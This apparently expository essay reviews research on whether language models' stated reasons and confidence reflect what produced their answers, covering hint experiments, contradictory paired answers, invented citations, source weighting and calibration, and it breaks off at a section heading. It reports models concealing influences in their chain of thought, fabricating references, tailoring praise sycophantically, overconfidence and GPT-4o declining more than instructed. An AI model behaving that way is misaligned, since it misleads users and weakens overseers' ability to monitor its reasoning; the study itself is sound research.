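People who use a chatbot can't see its activations. They see an answer, often with reasons and sources that may have played no part in producing it. Suppose a user gives a model a laboratory report and asks whether a sample contains more than 2 mg of lead. The model answers yes and cites the report's figure of 3.2 mg. If it would still answer yes to a report that gave 1.1 mg, the figure is part of a justification rather than an evidence chain, because it fits the answer but didn't lead to it.

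A model's explanation can read the same whether or not the reasons it gives produced the answer, so researchers have to change something and run the model again. Changing a reason that the model relied on should change the answer, while changing something that the explanation leaves out should not.

### Hint experiments

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A hint experiment tests whether this text mentions something that affected the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran one on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, then answered them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as an influence. Another model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

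In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models followed cues such as an expert's supposed opinion without mentioning them in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues used the same method on two newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

Young found higher rates of acknowledgment. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended little on a model's size but varied a lot from hint to hint.

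| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young used a looser method that counted any mention of the professor, that rate rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. So the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor but often didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure from 2025. Young thinks this is probably because the new hints were more explicit and the judge's standard was broader, though the model may also have changed.

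Many users read only the final answer, which leaves out even more than the reasoning does. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words associated with each hint. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted answer, only the reasoning contained such a word. Both contained one in 32.4% of cases, and neither did in 11.8%. The measure is crude, because words like "source" and "pattern" can appear for other reasons, and are more likely to in a long chain of thought.

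A model that works with tools also gets information from search results, emails and saved notes. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's reasoning mentions information from these sources as readily as information from the user's message. They asked 15 open-weight models about topics such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees and included signs of the user's politics or other preferences, placing the same text either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

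When an answer matched the user's preference, every model's reasoning was less likely to include a stated decision to tailor the answer if the preference came from a tool than if it came from the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. For example, suppose half the answers match the preference in both cases, and the reasoning behind those matching answers includes the decision 60% of the time with the user's message but 20% of the time with the tool. Then 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all answers match without a stated decision in the first case, and 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% do in the second.

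But some of those matches may be coincidences. Answers matched the preference only 43% to 58% of the time, and each scenario came in two versions with opposite preferences. A model that ignored the preference and always took the same side would match it half the time, and there would be no influence for its reasoning to mention. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by including only cases where the model hadn't taken a firm position without the cue.

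The written reasoning of newer models is not clearly more faithful, meaning closer to the process that produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what AI companies report about faithfulness. OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less faithful in some scenarios than a previous-generation model. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its models, but less of it in the more powerful ones. The companies use different tests, so nobody can rank their models from these reports.

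GPT-6 Astra can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. When a model doesn't need the written steps to reach an answer, the steps are weaker evidence of how it got there.

### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can test a model's written steps directly by changing them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments in which a model could still reach the correct answer after researchers cut its reasoning short or inserted errors into it.

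This result could mean that the model didn't use the written steps, or that it corrected the error along the way. To tell which, researchers have to check whether the later steps fix the error or continue as though it weren't there.

### The same answer to opposite questions

Few ordinary questions come with a planted hint, so unfaithful reasoning might be rare in normal use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for it by asking pairs of opposite questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A.

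One pair involved the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In one of those correct answers, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one response, it argued that the places were too far apart for the comparison to mean anything. If the reasoning about hemispheres had produced the first answer, it should have produced a yes to the second question.

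Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 leading models on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did at least 50 percentage points better on one question than on its opposite, and the difference fitted a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

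Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning left out 75% of the hints that changed its answers. This doesn't conflict with the 0.04%, because the 75% is a share of only the answers that a hint changed, while the 0.04% is a share of all the pairs. A model can leave out most of the things that sway it and still have a low rate across all pairs if it is rarely swayed.

The reasons a model gives might still produce its contradictory answers, if changing the order of the names leads it to recall different facts. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to fully explain the contradictions, because they could partly detect the bias in a model's activations before it had written any reasoning.

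### Whether explanations help predict answers

An incomplete explanation can still contain useful information about the model that gave it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to judge cases and explain their answers. In one task, the models judged whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted what each model would answer about a similar patient, with and without its explanation.

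The explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models. Mayne and colleagues measured the improvement as

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 25% of the possible improvement (0.05 / 0.20). The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when those models were stronger. A model's own explanations must therefore contain some information about the model that an outsider couldn't work out from its answer.

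But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between doing nothing, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to do nothing and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first. An explanation written after the answer can't have produced it, though it may describe what did. So their results are evidence that explanations often describe a model's criteria, but they don't show whether the written reasons led to the answer.

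### Three ways a citation can fail

A source that a model cites may not exist, may not support the claim, or may support the claim but have had no effect on the answer. Each of these problems requires a different check.

A reader can detect an invented source by looking up the reference. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. In a later test described in Nature, GPT-4o wrote six reviews about mental health with 176 references in total. Nearly 20% of the references were invented and 45% of the rest contained errors, so fewer than half were both real and free of errors.

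Two of the newest models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely invent references, though some other models still do. Queen and Zou (2026) found this in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, when they repeated tests from 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Of the 50 findings, 44% had largely stopped being true and another 34% had weakened.

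Invented references remain in the scientific literature, though. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 that don't exist. A separate audit of biomedical papers, published in The Lancet, found more than 4,000 invented references and a more than twelvefold increase in their rate over three years (Fortune, 2026). Yin's figure doesn't contradict the Stanford results, because models released in 2026 can't have written the papers from 2025. People can also invent references, but the rise followed the spread of language models.

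The Stanford study had mixed results on sycophancy. Models had largely stopped abandoning correct answers when challenged, but they had become more likely to match their praise to the user's preference. The first result is a trend across models, so individual models may still give way, as 15 did in the research on false climate claims.

The growth in tailored praise is relevant to whether the reasons a model gives produce its answer. Suppose a model praises an essay's structure when the user likes the essay and criticises the same structure when the user dislikes it. The structure can't have produced both verdicts.

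A model can cite a real source that doesn't support its claim, even when ordinary software prevents it from inventing references. Aaron Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes a system in which the model cites each document only by an identification number. A separate program checks that the number belongs to a document the search returned, then fills in the title and other details. The reference is therefore always real, but the sentence attached to it may still misrepresent the document.

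An auditor has to compare each claim with its source to find such errors. For example, a real report about lead in a town's soil doesn't support a claim about the town's tap water. Public broadcasters found poor sourcing, among other problems, when they assessed chatbots' answers about the news in 2025.

A model can cite a source that supports its claim but had no effect on its answer. An auditor who compared the claim with the source would find nothing wrong. Only changing the source would show that the citation is what Reynolds calls decorative. GPT's ratings of news outlets came close to this, since they were almost as accurate without the outlets' homepages as with them.

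A model's reasoning doesn't always reveal that the model has set a source aside. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified the reasoning of three models that were supposed to be faithful to a source they were given. When GPT-4o failed, its reasoning typically discussed the document's structure without mentioning that the model was overriding the document. DeepSeek-V3 did better, and its reasoning was faithful to the task in 81.3% of cases. A model may have good reasons to reject a source, but a reader can't assess them if the model doesn't disclose that it rejected the source.

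### How models weigh conflicting documents

When sources disagree, a model that reasons from evidence should give more weight to better evidence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested this with workplace message threads in which four sources estimated the same figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In the main comparison, one source disagreed with the other three.

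They measured that source's influence as (ŷ − c) / (a − c), where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the dissenting figure and c is the average of the others. The score is 0 if the model's estimate matches the others' average and 1 if it matches the dissenter's figure. If the others average 82%, the dissenter gives 49% and the model answers 55%, the influence is (55 − 82) / (49 − 82), or about 0.82.

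Some of the dissenting messages contained impossible statistics. One gave a figure of 49% with a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for sampling error) of 48.97% to 49.03%. That interval is 0.06 percentage points wide, but with a sample of 2,400 it should be about 4 points wide.

All six models nearly always identified this kind of error when they reviewed the claim by itself, but they mostly failed to act on it in the message threads. Across the three subjects tested, adding impossible statistics to a description of a sound method raised the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the interval as suspicious in its reasoning but still gave the source significant weight.

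Jargon from the wrong field had almost no effect, so the models didn't accept everything that looked technical. They seem to have responded to whether the method sounded appropriate, without checking the numbers against it. In two models, classifiers could use the activations to tell valid statistics from impossible ones when the claim stood alone, but not when it appeared in a thread. Schuster and colleagues found a similar weakness, in that repeating a claim made models prefer a less credible source.

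Pradhan and Goley also tried prompts that told the models to check the statistics. They conclude that these prompts made models more sceptical of valid and impossible statistics alike. But in their results for Claude Opus 4.5, a prompt to check whether each source's numbers were consistent lowered the influence of impossible statistics by 0.24 and that of valid ones by only 0.05. The model could at least partly use its knowledge of statistics when prompted to.

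### People misreport their reasons too

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't report what caused their own judgments. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

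Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain such choices with plausible theories about why anyone would make them. As evidence, they reported that outsiders who had only read about an experiment gave much the same explanations as its participants. Mayne and colleagues, however, found that language models' own explanations were more informative than an outsider's. The tasks were too different to conclude that models' explanations reflect their reasons better than people's do.

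People also respond to the appearance of rigour. Pradhan and Goley cite an experiment in which meaningless equations improved non-experts' opinion of research.

A model's false account of one answer doesn't show that it never reasons from evidence. Similarly, a shopper who is wrong about why she chose a pair of stockings may still add up a ledger correctly and explain exactly how she did it.

People's mistakes about their own reasons don't make a model's explanations any more trustworthy. Where accuracy matters, people don't rely on each other's introspection. A technician's account of a lead measurement comes with an instrument log, and another laboratory can repeat the assay. A model's account needs similar support. In one respect, a model's account is easier to test than a person's, because researchers can run the same model thousands of times and change a single detail.

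### What would show a working evidence chain

To show that a model's reasons produce its answers, researchers would need facts that the model couldn't have learned in training. They could give it laboratory reports on 200 new samples and ask how much lead each one contains. For a 2 g sample with 1.6 mg of lead per gram, the model should cite the report, multiply the two numbers and answer 3.2 mg.

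Changing the concentration in the report to 2.55 mg per gram should change the answer to 5.1 mg. Changing the laboratory's address or adding a user's guess should leave it at 3.2 mg. If the report includes a note that the instrument failed its calibration check, the model should stop presenting 3.2 mg as reliable. Without the report, it should give no figure. Together, these results would show that the answer depends on the evidence the model cites and on whether that evidence is reliable.

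The written steps need a separate test. After the model has copied the concentration into its reasoning, researchers could change the copy from 1.6 to 2.55, leave the report unchanged and let the model continue. An answer of 5.1 mg would show that the model used the written figure. An answer of 3.2 mg with an explicit correction would suggest that it had gone back to the report. If it answered 3.2 mg without mentioning the discrepancy in its reasoning, the written steps would not show how it reached its answer.

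## Whether expressed confidence reports anything about the model

A chatbot questioned about its figure of 3.2 mg for a lead sample might reply that it is about 90% confident. The 90% could depend on something in the model that correlates with being right, or just be the sort of figure people give in such replies. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that a model learns how people express confidence, not how often those people are right. (All three are affiliated with a company that is developing an alternative to language models.) Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who deny that models can monitor their own uncertainty, likewise treat "I'm not sure" as only a linguistic construction.

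### Probability, activations and words

Researchers estimate a model's confidence from its output probabilities, its activations and its words. Probabilities are easy to read when the answer is a single token, such as the number of an option in a multiple-choice question. Longer answers are harder because different strings, such as "1961" and "4 August 1961", can both answer the same question. For these, researchers often sample many answers and count how many agree in meaning.

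Researchers train a probe on the model's activations to predict whether its answer is right. They can also ask the model how confident it is, and its reply is its expressed confidence, given either as a number or in words such as "I think" or "almost certainly".

These measures can disagree. A model might give an answer a probability of 0.55 and then add that it is 95% sure.

### Calibration and discrimination

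Researchers usually measure calibration, the match between confidence and how often answers are right, by the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort N answers into bins of similar confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, acc_b is the share of them that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0. If a model gave 90% confidence to 100 answers and got 60 right, its ECE would be 0.30.

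A model that answers 100 questions, gets 75 right and gives every answer 75% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. It is perfectly calibrated, but a reader can't use its confidence to tell which 25 answers are wrong.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Papers on confidence usually report it as AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for truth probes. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The model that gives everything 75% therefore scores 0.5. Another model might also get 75 of 100 answers right, but give 60 of them 95% confidence and the other 40 45% confidence. If 57 of the 60 and 18 of the 40 are right, its ECE is still 0, but its AUROC is about 0.82, and a reader can tell which 40 answers to check.

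A model can also discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated. If it gave 100% confidence to the 75 right answers and 90% to the 25 wrong ones, its AUROC would be 1 and its ECE 0.225. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination, because anyone with enough marked answers can work out how often the model's answers are right when it gives 90% confidence. Rescaling cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gives them all the same confidence.

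### Calibration before and after post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) was an early demonstration that researchers could get well-calibrated confidence from a language model. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) cites it, along with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, as evidence that pretraining produces well-calibrated models and post-training then worsens their calibration.

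The training objectives may explain this. In pretraining, if 60% of similar passages continue the same way, a model does best by giving that continuation a probability of 0.6. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning reward good answers, which can push the probability of the model's most probable answer from 0.6 towards 1 without making it correct more often. If training raises the probabilities but keeps them in the same order, the AUROC doesn't change, and rescaling can restore the calibration.

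According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence as a probability, such as "61%", and Tian and colleagues prompted models for numbers or for phrases such as "highly likely". *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that Xiong and colleagues later compared several ways of asking models for their confidence and found persistent miscalibration with all of them.

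### Overconfidence in recent studies

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated and internal confidence in 30 models on ten tasks. On individual questions, the two were weakly related on average, though the relationship was stronger for easier questions and more capable base models. Instruction-tuned models often stated higher confidence and were worse calibrated. Prompts that encouraged a confident attitude raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to internal confidence. The paper describes expressed confidence as a lossy channel, meaning that it carries only part of the internal signal.

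*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence was almost unrelated to other confidence signals. The correlation was 0.086, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Small changes to the prompt also changed how stated confidence behaved.

One reason is that models use only a few numbers to state their confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, had three small open models answer maths problems ten times each and state their confidence. The models gave a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of the answers, and their stated confidence in wrong answers also clustered at a few high values.

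Asking for a number may be a particularly poor way to find out how confident a model is. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-4B puzzles about hidden objects. In one, a stamp is in a yellow, a white or a black case, and it isn't in the black one. Is it in the yellow one? The model should answer that it might be. It was wrongly certain in 14% of such puzzles when it completed a sentence in words, in 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and in 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The last figure may be too high, because a 5 could also express certainty that the puzzle has no definite answer.

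*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes a study in which models were mostly overconfident and, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how they had done. Evidence on whether written reasoning helps is mixed. Yona and colleagues cite two studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better, while Liu and colleagues report one in which long reasoning made self-assessment worse.

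A model can have information about whether its answers are right even when its stated confidence is a poor guide. In small models whose stated confidence was close to useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, probes reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* calls this a readout failure, meaning that the signal exists but the model doesn't express it in words.

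### An experiment on declining to answer

A probe can find a signal that the model never uses. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues therefore tested whether confidence affects what models do. They gave 1,000 four-option factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

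In Phase 1, the models had to pick one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and rescaled it using another 1,000 questions. For GPT-4o, the best rescaling turned odds of 100 to 1 between two options into about 3 to 1, so the raw probabilities were far too extreme. In a separate prompt, each model received its own answer and rated how likely that answer was to be right, using ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

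In Phase 2, the researchers repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. GPT-4o got 300 questions right and 134 wrong, and declined 566. It declined more often when its Phase 1 probability was lower, and was equally likely to answer or decline when that probability was about 77%.

To check whether some topics simply attract caution, the researchers also measured each question's difficulty, its topic and wording, and how closely Wikipedia text matched it. GPT-4o's probability affected whether it declined about ten times as strongly as any of these. The check on topic and wording was incomplete because it covered only 23% of the variation in the numerical representations of the questions.

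Declining improved GPT-4o's accuracy only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If its answers had otherwise stayed the same, it would have got about 337 of the 566 declined questions right. The prompt may partly explain this, because it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. Choosing the fifth option could therefore mean "none of these" as well as "I don't know".

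In Phase 3, the researchers tested cause and effect by steering Gemma, the only model whose activations they changed. They found a confidence direction by comparing 25 correct answers that Gemma had given with high confidence to 25 correct answers it had given with low confidence. They then steered Gemma both ways along this direction on 500 other questions. Gemma declined 28% of these questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

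The researchers then estimated that about 67% of the steering's effect came from shifting probability between the fifth option and the four answers, which they interpret as a change in confidence. Another 26% came from a change in how readily Gemma declined at a given level of confidence.

The 67% is weaker evidence than it seems. The measure of confidence included the probability of the fifth option, which was to decline to answer, and Gemma always chose the most probable option. Anything that made Gemma more likely to decline would therefore count almost automatically as a change in confidence. The researchers also chose their high- and low-confidence examples by the gap between the best answer and the fifth option, so the direction may partly represent declining. The swing from 66.5% to 7% is still clear evidence that an internal signal controls whether Gemma answers.

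In Phase 4, the researchers told the models to answer only if they were more than T% confident, and varied T from 0 to 100. GPT-4o declined more often as T rose and less often when its Phase 1 probability was high, so it used both the instruction and its own confidence. But it was much more cautious than the instruction required. When its probability was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80, but it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46. Gemma rarely declined with the original wording, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well.

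### What the stated ratings added

In all four models, the phrase a model chose in Phase 1 helped predict whether it would decline in Phases 2 and 4, even after the researchers accounted for its probabilities. The ratings correlated with the probabilities at only about 0.3 to 0.4, so the ratings carried separate information, but they were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

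Gemma's activations just before it answered accounted for 39% of the variation in its ratings and 58% of the variation in its probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the ratings and probabilities are both partial readouts of a richer internal signal. In an earlier paper, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), several of the same researchers concluded that a model computes its stated confidence while answering, even if nobody has asked for it, and retrieves it later.

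These results count against the claim that a model's words about its confidence are only linguistic constructions. If the ratings were just a habit of speech, they shouldn't help predict what the model does under a different prompt, unless some feature of the questions influenced both. The ratings still helped predict this after the researchers controlled for difficulty and other features.

However, the ratings may reflect the model more than the facts. The same activations in Gemma separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. They also contained almost no information about either kind of confidence until Gemma had processed the answer options, so it is unclear whether Gemma represented, from the question alone, whether it could answer correctly.

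All four models are older, and they answered without writing out any reasoning. Choosing from four options and ten phrases is also easier to study than a conversation, where a model has to produce both the answer and any hedge itself.

### The cost of avoiding errors

Yona and colleagues argue that confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough for a model to avoid most errors by declining doubtful questions. In the studies they reviewed, AUROC, a measure of this separation, was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. A method that compares the meanings of repeated answers averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, and GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions. Kumaran and colleagues measured 0.90 for GPT-4o's probabilities, but they used multiple-choice questions with options like "Golden Gate".

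Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, with almost perfectly calibrated confidence and an AUROC of 0.71. They then raised the confidence required to answer until wrong answers fell to 5% of all questions. This discarded 52% of the right answers.

On 1,000 questions, the simulated model starts with 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones. To cut the wrong answers to 50, it must also withhold 390 right ones, or 52%. It then answers only 410 questions, and about 12% of those answers are still wrong. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would withhold about 28% of its right answers, and that share falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches about 0.95.

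Changing how the simulation distributes confidence would change the exact percentages but would not remove the trade-off. Yona and colleagues think developers often won't accept such losses, and common scoring methods that reward guessing also discourage developers from accepting them.

Yona and colleagues also conjecture that models may lack the information needed to separate all their errors from their correct answers. On their account, models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts and much less by getting better at recognising which facts they lack. The conjecture is harder to establish, because a low AUROC could also mean that researchers haven't found the best way to read the signal. They acknowledge this objection but doubt that a universal truth signal exists for rare facts.

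### Faithful uncertainty

Instead of discarding those 390 right answers, a model could give them with a suitable hedge. Yona and colleagues call the aim faithful uncertainty, which means that the confidence a model expresses matches its internal confidence in that particular answer. They measure internal confidence by asking the same question many times:

internal confidence = 1 − share of repeated answers that contradict the answer

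Suppose a model says that a bridge opened in 1932, but 4 of 10 repeated answers give a different year, so its internal confidence is 0.6. Another model then estimates how likely the claim would seem to a reader, judging only by its wording. "It opened in 1932" might score 0.95, which is 0.35 above the internal confidence, so the answer's faithfulness is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. "It was probably 1932" might score 0.6, which would give it a faithfulness of 1.

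Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a version of this measure that weights each confidence level equally, where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's internal confidence. Hedging every answer in the same way wouldn't raise the score, because the hedge wouldn't distinguish low-confidence answers from high-confidence ones.

Faithful uncertainty means that a model's wording honestly reflects its state, not that its answers are true. If the bridge opened in 1931 and the model answers 1932 all ten times, "It opened in 1932" is perfectly faithful but wrong. Yona and colleagues call such errors honest mistakes, which only better knowledge can fix. In Nozick's terms, the model's wording would track its internal confidence, but its answer might not track the facts.

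This limited aim may be easier to achieve than eliminating errors, because checking it requires only the model's own behaviour. It would also answer the objection in *The Polite Liar* that a well-calibrated model may still state a doubtful date without hedging.

**Deciding when to search.** Yona and colleagues argue that models with search engines also need faithful uncertainty. A search engine can supply a missing fact, but the model still has to decide when to search and how much weight to give the results. It could answer directly when its confidence is high, search when its confidence is low, and flag a conflict when a result contradicts something it was sure of. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which current systems searched too often because they lacked such a confidence signal.

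Low confidence can't be the only trigger for a search, however. A bare model could still assign high confidence to the finance minister's name after the minister had resigned, and a system that searched only when confidence was low would miss the change. The system would also need a rule for searching when facts are likely to have changed.

### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Developers can reward a model for the confidence it states as well as for its answer. A common reward is

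reward = z − (c − z)²

where c is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%. The best policy is to state the true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% costs 0.24 on average, while stating 100% costs 0.40.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used this reward on factual questions. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. They also report that the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers grew, which matters because a model could get a low ECE by giving every answer a confidence of about 36%. The share of errors that they classed as strongly overconfident fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The training seems to have sharpened a confidence signal that the model already had, which fits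 the idea of a readout failure.

They also trained a model to print a marker when its reasoning became unreliable, so that the system could search before it answered. On questions set aside during development, the trained system flagged 576 of its 653 wrong answers for search, compared with 128 of 848 before training. In a test on six datasets, the marker appeared with 59% of wrong answers, up from 38%. The model still got more than 70% of the test questions wrong, so even random markers would often have appeared beside errors.

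The benefits carry over only partly to new subjects. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths, then tested it on eight maths datasets and eight on other subjects, such as general knowledge and reading. They also tried fine-tuning the model on more varied confidence figures before using the reward.

| Training | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
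| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Confidence reward | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Fine-tuning, then reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

With fine-tuning and the reward, calibration improved greatly on the other subjects, but AUROC rose only from 0.657 to 0.713. Fine-tuning alone improved calibration on those subjects but made discrimination worse. A model can reduce its ECE by learning to lower all its confidence figures, without getting better at recognising its errors.

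Wang and colleagues added the fine-tuning because reinforcement learning can adjust only the confidence levels that a model states during training. If a model nearly always states 90% or more, it is rarely rewarded for stating 30%, even when 30% would earn a better reward. They had the model answer each training question 50 times and set each answer's target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer was right, or 0% if it was wrong. If the model got 20 of the 50 right, the target was 70% for a right answer and 20% for a wrong one. They used equal numbers of examples for each target, and the model learned to state low confidence in its wrong answers without learning to imitate the reasoning in those answers.

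Training a model to hedge in words also requires a scale that matches phrases to levels of confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) groups phrases in steps of 5 percentage points, based on people's ratings of how confident each phrase sounds. An answer with 62% confidence gets a phrase from the group between 60% and 65%. Liu and colleagues report that rewarding accurate self-assessment during training consistently made models' expressions of uncertainty more faithful.

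Yona and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on fixed examples is risky because the right hedge depends on what the model has learned so far. If an example pairs "I don't know" with a question the model can answer, fine-tuning teaches the model to express uncertainty it doesn't have.

### Telling a report from a style

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, warn that stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication rather than the model's state. Training can make this harder to detect. For example, a model that usually gets questions containing rare names wrong could score well by hedging on all of them. The hedges would be useful on average but wouldn't depend on whether the model had learned the particular fact.

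Mazzaccara and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-4B's internal activity controls its hedges. They identified 20 features, or patterns of activity, that were stronger in the uncertain puzzles and made words such as "might" more likely. Strengthening these features turned 32 of 34 wrongly certain sentences into hedged ones, and suppressing them removed hedges from sentences that should have had them. The features also changed 30 of 82 wrongly certain answers to "I don't know", so they affected more than a few hedging words. But they corrected only 1 of 241 wrong ratings on the scale from 1 to 5.

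The hedges therefore have an identifiable internal cause, but that cause could still just produce cautious speech. The researchers had selected the features partly for their effect on hedging words. The puzzles contained all the relevant information, so they didn't test whether the model could recognise that it had never learned a fact.

A stronger experiment would change what a model has learned while keeping the questions the same. Researchers could choose 400 little-known bridges whose opening years a model doesn't know, then train one copy on articles about a random 200 and another copy on articles about the rest. Both copies would then answer the same 400 questions in their own words. If the hedges reflect what a model knows, each copy should hedge only about the bridges it wasn't trained on. If the hedges are just a style prompted by obscure names, both copies should hedge on the same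 questions.

The researchers could also include bridges for which 60% of the articles give one year and 40% another. A model that reports its confidence should hedge more on these than on bridges whose articles all agree.

Researchers would then use multiple-choice questions with no hedging words to look for an internal confidence signal, and steer the model along it during ordinary conversation. If steering changed how firmly the model stated the same year, and the hedges had also followed what each copy learned, the hedges would be reports of the model's internal state. If the hedges had followed the names of the bridges and steering had no effect on them, the hedges would be a matter of style.

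## Whether a model can admit ignorance, and why it often guesses

A chatbot that has no figure for how much lead is in a sample can make one up, give a hedged guess or say that it doesn't know. Kumaran and colleagues' steering experiment showed that an internal signal can control whether a model declines a multiple-choice question. When a model has to write its own answer, whether it declines also depends on how familiar the name in the question is.

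### Known and unknown names

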